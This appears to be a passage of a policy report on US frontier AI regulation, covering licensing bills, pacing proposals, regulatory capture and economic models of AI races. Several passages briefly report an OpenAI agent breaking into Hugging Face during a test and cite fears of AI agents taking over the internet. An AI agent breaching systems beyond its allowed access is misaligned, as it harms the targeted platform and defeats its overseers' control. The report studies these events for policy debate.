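Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, for willful violations, up to 10 years in prison. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

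As introduced, the bill would bar states from requiring a developer to obtain certification, registration or any other approval related to catastrophic risk before it trains or releases a model. It would not create a federal license for frontier developers.

Anthropic's October draft would require a judge's order before any suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Amodei's November 30 outline would go further than his company's draft by requiring risk assessments before training.

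A Senate draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would also owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would cover only the most capable models, and Reuters names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that make them. The power to block a release is closer to pre-release approval than the House bill's emergency orders are, but how close depends on whether a developer could release a model if the government did not respond. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had published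 no text by mid-September.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the operator sells access, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Lieu, a California Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

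### After the election

The House bill has not moved since July 23, when the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It began with three sponsors from each party. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audits but not the whole bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks audits by private organizations are insufficient and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

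Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. It would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a state could then try to require licenses as a stricter safeguard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that Trahan released an outline on November 19 but no full text.

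The Senate talks had stalled before the election. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the vote. Cruz said any committee session on the bill would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. When the new Congress begins, he loses the chair and most of his control over the terms.

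### Limiting the pace

A common rule on pace would slow every developer equally and exclude none. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues for slowing down. The Straits Times reports his fear that AI agents acting together could take over the whole internet in six months to a year. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

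A common rule is appealing because a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that do not. Its effect on the number of developers depends on how Congress writes it. Suppose the leader's largest training run used 10^27 operations and a newcomer's used 10^26. If the law let each developer double its own previous record once a year, the newcomer would take four years to pass the leader's present level, and by then the leader could be at 16 times that level. The rule would preserve the ranking almost as firmly as a cap on the number of developers. If the law instead set one ceiling for everyone, at 2 × 10^27 operations, the newcomer could try to catch up at once. More developers would then reach the frontier, which advocates of a small field fear.

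AI developers that agreed among themselves to slow down would risk breaking US antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products restricts what customers can buy. Safety is a weak defense, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

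The companies can still lobby together for a statutory limit, which would need no agreement among them. Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. An exemption has risks, since executives who meet to discuss research schedules can also discuss prices or how to keep newcomers out. A statutory limit carries less of this risk, but Congress would have to pass it.

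The only agreement the companies have signed does not limit the pace of AI development. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its duties resemble some in the FRONTIER Act, though it lacks the Act's licensed verifier, fines and power to suspend a model.

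### Regulating a few firms as utilities

Other scholars expect costs to keep the field small whatever the law does, and ask what obligations the few remaining developers should have to everyone else. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that a few large producers can undercut many small ones, because training a leading model is very expensive while serving one more customer is cheap. They want competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers where possible. If it stays concentrated anyway, they suggest regulating the leading models somewhat like public utilities.

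Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), apply the law of railroads, telephone networks and other utilities to the whole AI supply chain, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. Two of their tools directly affect who can enter the market. Open access requires a company that controls an essential input to sell it to everyone on fair and equal terms. Structural separation bars such a company from competing with the customers who depend on that input.

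Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also compete with it. An open-access duty would stop them from charging a rival more or making it wait longer for chips. A separation duty would make them choose between their cloud and model businesses. Either duty would help a sixth developer more than an unlimited supply of licenses would, because newcomers lack computing power.

Open access is harder to reconcile with safety at the level of models. A developer that must serve all customers equally cannot refuse customers just because it distrusts them, yet it may need to keep most of them from using a model that can write cyberattacks. The law could allow refusals under published safety rules that apply to everyone. Regulators, who would know much less about the model than the developer, would then have to judge whether a refusal was a precaution or a way to hurt a competitor.

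Utility regulation also has a poor record of admitting new competitors. Regulators often paired the duty to serve with protection from competition, reasoning that a company could not otherwise bear the duty. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938, admitted no new major carrier in the four decades before Congress deregulated the industry. Neither open access nor separation requires such protection, but a regulated company has a strong incentive to ask for it.

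### Whether a high standard becomes a cap

Critics of conduct rules object that a demanding standard in effect caps the number of developers. This objection is strong against a permit like the one in *Certified Safe*. While a developer waits for either of the permit's approvals, it earns nothing from the new model but still pays for staff and machines, and a well-funded incumbent can wait longer than a newcomer.

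Supporters reply that duties can increase with a developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill targets a handful of companies and spares startups. The thresholds largely support his claim. A company with MiniMax's 2024 research computing budget of $141 million would spend $423 million on computing in three years, less than half the amount needed to enter the second tier. A company entering the top tier has spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development. If the verifier and related duties cost that company $100 million a year, they would take up 3% of its spending. Under a rule that ignored size, the same cost would equal 71% of MiniMax's computing budget.

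Scaling duties by a developer's size leaves a gap because size is a poor measure of danger. Under the bill, a developer that spends $9 billion in three years needs no verifier, even if its model is as capable as those of larger rivals. The under secretary can raise the bill's thresholds but cannot lower them, although cheaper training will keep bringing dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller budgets. Basing duties on tested capabilities would close this gap, but a small company with a very capable model would then bear the full cost of those duties.

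A shortage of verifiers could still limit entry. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, compares the plan to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The bill partly guards against this problem. The duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the government has licensed one with room for a client, and the Government Accountability Office must report every year on whether the market has enough capacity.

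A company that reached the top tier later would have 90 days to find a verifier. If the few verifiers in business had no capacity, it could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, for a shortage it did not cause. It could keep operating unless a court ordered otherwise, so the fines would make growth much more expensive but would not prohibit it. Congress could solve most of this problem by suspending the requirement for any developer that applies to every licensed verifier and finds none available.

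## The case against licensing, and the charge of regulatory capture

Better drafting could fix a shortage of verifiers or a long wait for a permit. Some critics object to licensing however the law is drafted, because they think a government that decides who may build the most capable models will end up protecting the companies that already build them. Many of these critics write or depend on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. They want similar openness for AI models and think it would make AI safer.

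### The open-source case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licenses in a 2023 article in AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They doubted that governments could enforce a license for more than a few years, since training costs keep falling. They also worried that if licensing worked, only a handful of companies could build leading models, and thousands of applications would depend on the same few models.

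Narayanan and Kapoor call this dependence a monoculture. A single flaw in a widely used model can expose every application built on it, and many applications already relied on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in 2023. Monoculture can also make decisions uniform. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, each of which independently rejects 70% of candidates. The chance of at least one offer is 97%. If all ten rely on one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance falls to 30%. Real employers would give the model different instructions, so the gap would be smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that a few providers would set the limits of acceptable speech and influence their users' opinions on a massive scale.

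The theft formula includes the number of places where a thief could strike but, as the monoculture argument shows, leaves out the number of people one flaw would harm. The monoculture argument applies to concentration from any cause, however, and GPT-3.5 became dominant without any license. The argument counts against licensing only if licensing leaves fewer suppliers than there would otherwise be.

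Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a longer argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He started from a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper in which Anderljung and colleagues suggested licenses. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, since nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm. He argues that a regulator that insists on a guarantee can only let the public use the model through a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while the developer's own staff can study, retrain and use the full model without restrictions.

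If AI becomes very powerful, that difference in access becomes a difference in power. Howard expects outsiders to try to get the full model through theft and bribery, or by rising to the top of the companies and agencies that control it. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology. He thinks the board could therefore become the most powerful group in the world, which would make it an obvious target for capture.

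Howard also explains why open-source developers object even to standards that apply equally to everyone. If two companies trained identical models on identical data, the one that published its weights would fail a test that the other passed, because anyone can retrain a published model for a new purpose. A safety standard for release could therefore exclude open models without mentioning them.

He would regulate how people use AI. People who misuse a model would be liable for the harm, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments would protect dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, and experts everywhere could use open models to build defenses. A breach in July 2026 supports this last point. Hugging Face defended itself against an attack by an OpenAI agent with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity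 work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

The same breach undermines another of Howard's premises, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had access to the model. Howard could reply that a test is a use. But a law on uses would then have to govern what developers do inside their own laboratories, which is much of what a development license would do.

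Howard thought in 2023 that many large companies could avoid being shut out by spending about $100 million on a model of their own. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work only if a few private laboratories let them. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its product's answers for users who seemed to be training a rival model. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

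Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons where scientists from many institutions could do frontier work in the open. He concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. The gatekeepers he describes are private companies, so his essay is not a direct argument against state licensing, and a law could even require those companies to admit outside researchers. But a cap on the number of licenses would be a problem for his proposal, because companies could hold all of them and leave none for the commons.

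### Who opposes licensing

More than 1,800 people signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter hosted in October 2023 by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They included the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, Meta's Yann LeCun, Narayanan, and executives of the French developer Mistral. The signatories argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that open models make it easier for new companies to enter the market. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite that warning, but the signatories did not mention licenses and acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should release open models.

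In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Although the bill did not require licenses, Mozilla (2024) opposed it, warning of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem. The governor vetoed the bill.

IBM came to oppose licensing explicitly during 2023. At the Senate hearing that May, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued against a new AI agency, but when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether developers should need a license, she said some tools potentially should require one (transcript in Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). By September, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was writing that "we should not create a licensing regime for AI". His article, reprinted as Inquirer's *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, predicted that licenses would raise costs, hurt small and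 open-source developers and "cement the market power of a few players". IBM repeated the argument to a Colorado task force in 2024 (Hagemann, *From Principles to Practice*, 2024) and was still making it in April 2025 (Daily Tribune, 2025).

IBM had commercial reasons for this view. It founded the AI Alliance with Meta in December 2023 to promote open AI, and it published its own Granite models in May 2024. IBM was not among the leading developers, so a license for frontier models would mostly have protected its competitors. But in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna accepts guardrails and government security reviews, though he wants the reviews to take days or weeks.

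Mark Zuckerberg made the broadest case for openness in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He thinks safety comes from a balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that widely available AI would help cybersecurity defenders repair every system. He rejects a fixed review timetable for every release because he thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. He proposes instead that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that officials can protect critical systems early.

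The lawyer example works because both sides use equal tools in the same contest. A biological attack is different because the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defenders must develop, make and distribute a treatment. Zuckerberg recognizes that this risk has few precedents. He proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, and would adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerged, which is a poor plan when the first example could be a pandemic.

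Meta also has a commercial interest in open models, and its enthusiasm for them has varied. Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution, according to Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). Late in 2025 Meta turned to a closed model, Spark, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate over the future* (2026). Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model that Meta released alongside Zuckerberg's essay, is much smaller than the leading models and runs on a computer with a single graphics card. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) observed that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration had already told developers that it would leave open-weight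 models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited by The Straits Times.

### What economists mean by capture

The accusation that AI companies want licenses for their own benefit dates back to Altman's proposal. As Altman prepared to testify in May 2023, a National Review writer remarked that he was calling for rules after building ChatGPT without any, and assumed that Altman wanted his product to stay ahead of its competitors.

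The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which holds that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Control over the entry of new rivals is prominent among the favors he says a government can grant. Suppose a license costs an established company $100 million a year but keeps out a competitor that would have reduced its profits by $500 million a year. The company gains $400 million a year from a rule that appears to burden it. Its customers pay higher prices, but each loses too little to organize against the rule, while a few large companies can easily coordinate to support it.

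Stigler looked for evidence in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He concluded that the limits reflected the strength of the interests involved as well as the condition of the roads.

A company can benefit from a regulation without having captured the regulator. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore set a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse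 off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule that still does some good. Companies can also use their influence to weaken regulation, the reverse of Stigler's account, and Carpenter calls this corrosive capture.

The United States has no licensing system for frontier AI developers, so nobody can show that companies have captured one. The charge of regulatory capture is a prediction, and the best available evidence for or against it is what the companies have asked for.

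### What the developers have asked for

Altman supported licensing more firmly in person than in writing in 2023. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. This wording left open whether the government could refuse anyone. At the hearing he chose the stricter option, saying he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. When Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants and asked whether developers should need licenses, Altman answered that OpenAI had been calling for this.

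Six days later Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international inspection agency for the most capable systems. The proposal would have exempted companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold from licenses and audits. That exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to suppress small competitors, though it would not have helped a company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

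OpenAI was less welcoming to regulation elsewhere. Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union the year before to avoid strict duties for general-purpose models, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. A company can consistently support a license for future models and oppose rules for present ones, but the license would have placed no burden on OpenAI in 2023, while the European rules would have applied to its products.

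Other large companies were divided on licensing. In May 2023 Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Microsoft owned many such data centers, so its proposal fits Stigler's theory better than Altman's does. The next month Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to rely on existing regulators, with help from a central standards body, and opposed a single department of AI.

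In 2024, AI companies took positions on an actual bill, California's SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that would have limited enforcement before any harm occurred, and after lawmakers accepted some of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then trying to catch up with the leaders, supported the bill. If established companies saw heavy regulation mainly as a barrier to newcomers, we would expect most of them to have supported the bill and a challenger to have opposed it. Their positions fit a simpler explanation, that companies dislike duties and legal risk that would soon apply to them.

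In 2025 Altman rejected prior approval. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was leading, and it did not address a license limited to the most dangerous models. Altman did not explicitly withdraw his 2023 proposal, although the agency he had described would have had to approve some models in advance. OpenAI had already asked the White House that March for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and for relief from state AI laws.

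Anthropic moved toward regulation over the same period. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Its federal draft of October 2026 went further than SB 53, and Amodei's November outline went further than the draft.

OpenAI changed direction again on September 9, 2026, when it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Congress was already investigating the Hugging Face breach. Altman may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, since Chinese competition looked more urgent in 2025 and runaway agents looked more dangerous in 2026. But OpenAI's positions also followed the political mood closely. It asked for a license when senators were eager to regulate, for a light touch under an administration opposed to regulation, and for national rules after its own accident.

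### Studies of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence on American AI policy. They then sorted the channels of influence that the experts described. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the influence of industry money on academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Seven mentioned the status of industry figures, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

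The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. That is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers against newcomers. However, the study's seventeen interviews show only what informed people believe, and agenda-setting may rank first because it is easy to notice. The researchers did not measure whether lobbying changed any particular rule, which is the hardest step of Carpenter and Moss's test to meet.

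Spending figures show how much organizations lobby on AI, but not which policies they favor. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted 451 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while it was moving away from licensing. Campaign money has gone to both sides. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

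New York's RAISE Act shows how difficult it is to prove capture even when a rule becomes weaker. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, seeking a weaker law, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, including cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But she also wanted New York's law to resemble California's so that companies would not face two sets of rules, and a reasonable official might have done this without any lobbying.

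### Revenue thresholds in state laws

The state laws burden large developers most, the opposite of what one would expect if large companies had written them to exclude small ones. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. Those companies must publish a safety framework, report to the state on the risks of models they use internally, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must still publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. The final version of New York's law uses the same $500 million threshold, which replaced an earlier test based on computing costs.

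The threshold protects most newcomers, but among the companies above it, larger ones still have an advantage. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. The smaller company would still spend far less on compliance than on computing, so these duties are unlikely to keep it out.

Like the FRONTIER Act's tiers, the threshold can miss a developer with a dangerous model. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a very capable model and still avoid the heavier duties because it had no customers. A large competitor that complained about this gap would be right, even though it would also benefit from closing it.

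### Motive, advantage and truth

The charge of regulatory capture combines claims about what established companies want, what they would gain and whether the danger is real. Critics often treat these as a single argument, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the others.

The evidence that established companies want licenses is limited. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for them in 2023, but Google preferred oversight by existing regulators and Meta opposed fixed reviews. OpenAI's chief executive called prior approval disastrous two years after proposing it. Companies have more consistently sought a single federal rule in place of many state ones.

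Whether the leading companies would gain depends on the license. A cap of five developers would protect them whether or not they had asked for it. A license open to anyone who met a clear standard would help them less, and a slow approval process could hurt them if foreign or open-weight developers did not need a license. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which suggests that a company could lose a lot by waiting for approval while an unlicensed rival released its model. Established companies would gain most from a license that covered every serious competitor and that only they could afford. This is a reason to examine the cost and reach of each proposal, since a company could benefit from a badly designed license that its lobbyists had opposed.

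A company's motive for supporting licensing, or the advantage it would gain, does not show that the safety argument is false. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons and the bootleggers wanted to be rid of legal competitors, but the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right. Some people who distrust AI companies also support government controls on them. At the 2023 hearing the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the companies, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and Digital Watch's transcript also records him backing licenses. Sanders distrusts the companies too, and his bill would make them apply for charters. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon has to be settled by testing the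 model, and the answer is the same whoever profits from it.

Motive matters when a company supplies the evidence. Developers run many of the tests that reveal dangerous capabilities, and a company that hoped for a license might exaggerate the results, while one that feared delay might play them down. Independent testers with full access to the models would reduce both problems. The motives of licensing's opponents call for the same caution. IBM and Meta gain from open models, and Mistral's executives signed the openness letter, but that does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's point that one flaw in a dominant model can affect thousands of applications.

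## Whether fewer developers would mean less risk

Advocates of a small field still have to show that it would be safer, regardless of who profits. The theft formula, which treats developers' risks as independent, supports their case only if each developer's risk stays the same when the field shrinks. For example, one developer with a 15% risk of causing a disaster is slightly more dangerous than three with a 5% risk each, whose combined risk is about 14%.

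Competition can change the risk each developer poses. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this effect, and their models reach different conclusions about whether having fewer developers is safer.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can increase the risk even if all of them are careful and public-spirited. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. If all of them act on their own judgment, somebody takes the action more often than is good for the group, because it happens whenever even one member underestimates the harm enough to go ahead.

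Suppose that publishing the weights of a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to train it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. Even if nobody steals anything or behaves badly, the chance that somebody publishes the weights is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage members of a group from acting alone and works without shrinking the group. If five developers could release a model only when at least three of them agreed, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken release would be under 1%, less than a tenth of the risk with a single developer deciding alone. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for shared release decisions or pre-release approval than for a cap on the number of developers.

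Independent actors also take good steps that a cautious majority would block. A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not support their principle. But the argument Bostrom and colleagues make is stronger for model weights than for most discoveries, because a developer that publishes weights by mistake cannot take them back.

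### Racing to the Precipice

The curse concerns honest mistakes, but competition can also lead developers to take risks that they recognize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.

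The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, and skill matters more when μ is larger. Dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score. That is often enough to win when capabilities range from 0 to 1, but rarely when they range from 0 to 10.

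Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains d × s × e/μ. Its AI is also more likely to fail, but that matters only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so it loses d/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), where the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

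When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each of the five teams will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about how safe its own AI would be.

The results depend on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two values of μ, with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1): two teams | Skill matters little (μ = 1): five teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 10): two teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 10): five teams |
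|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams make the race safer in just one of these settings, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that setting, only teams that know they are weak cut their precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up. In a larger field the runner-up is usually closer, so the leader takes more risk.

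Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. Nobody has measured μ or e for AI, so the model indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a developer in fourth place adds no danger of its own. In practice, that developer's weights could be stolen, just as any other developer's could.

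*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human participants, who chose between safe development and unsafe development that let them move faster. Those who were behind in the race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the private-capability case, in which weak teams take the risks. A larger field has more developers behind the leader, which suggests that more of them would be tempted to choose unsafe development. But each participant faced only one opponent, so the experiment did not test the effect of field size.

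### Why two rivals could be the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion for cases with more than two developers. One of his motivating cases is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million. Polborn calls that kind of precision fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

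In his own model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. A developer that is more cautious than its most reckless rival therefore weakens its own technology without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all developers choose the same restrictions.

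A developer's payoff is −1 after a catastrophe, v if it wins the contest and 0 if it survives but loses. The parameter k measures how strongly the contest favors the strongest technology. Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to how loose the developers' restrictions are. The lowest risk at which no developer wants to loosen its restrictions further is 1 / (1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)kv)), where N is the number of developers. With v = 0.1 and k = 30, this risk is 42% for two developers, 39% for three, 32% for five and 21% for ten. A single developer has no rival to beat, so it takes no risk.

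This is because a catastrophe is equally bad for a developer however many rivals it also destroys, while a small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest among ten developers than one between two. Polborn proves the result for developers that would turn down a 50-50 gamble between winning the prize and causing a catastrophe, which he thinks describes almost everyone. But he compares only the safest equilibrium for each number of developers. For any number, there is also an equilibrium in which every developer is completely reckless, since one careful developer among reckless ones protects nobody.

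On these assumptions, a cap that reduced the field from ten developers to two would double the risk. The arithmetic of independent risks does not apply here, because the model assumes that one unknown danger line applies to everyone's technology. The model fits dangers in the technology itself better than thefts and accidents, which happen to developers one at a time.

In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, having more firms raises the risk of doom. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety, and when more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. The main difference from the earlier model is that safety now uses resources a firm could have spent on moving faster.

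Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. Below it, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, and more resources per firm can pay for more safety. Above it, each firm expects to lose but races anyway, because a rival's catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. More resources per firm then make catastrophe more likely.

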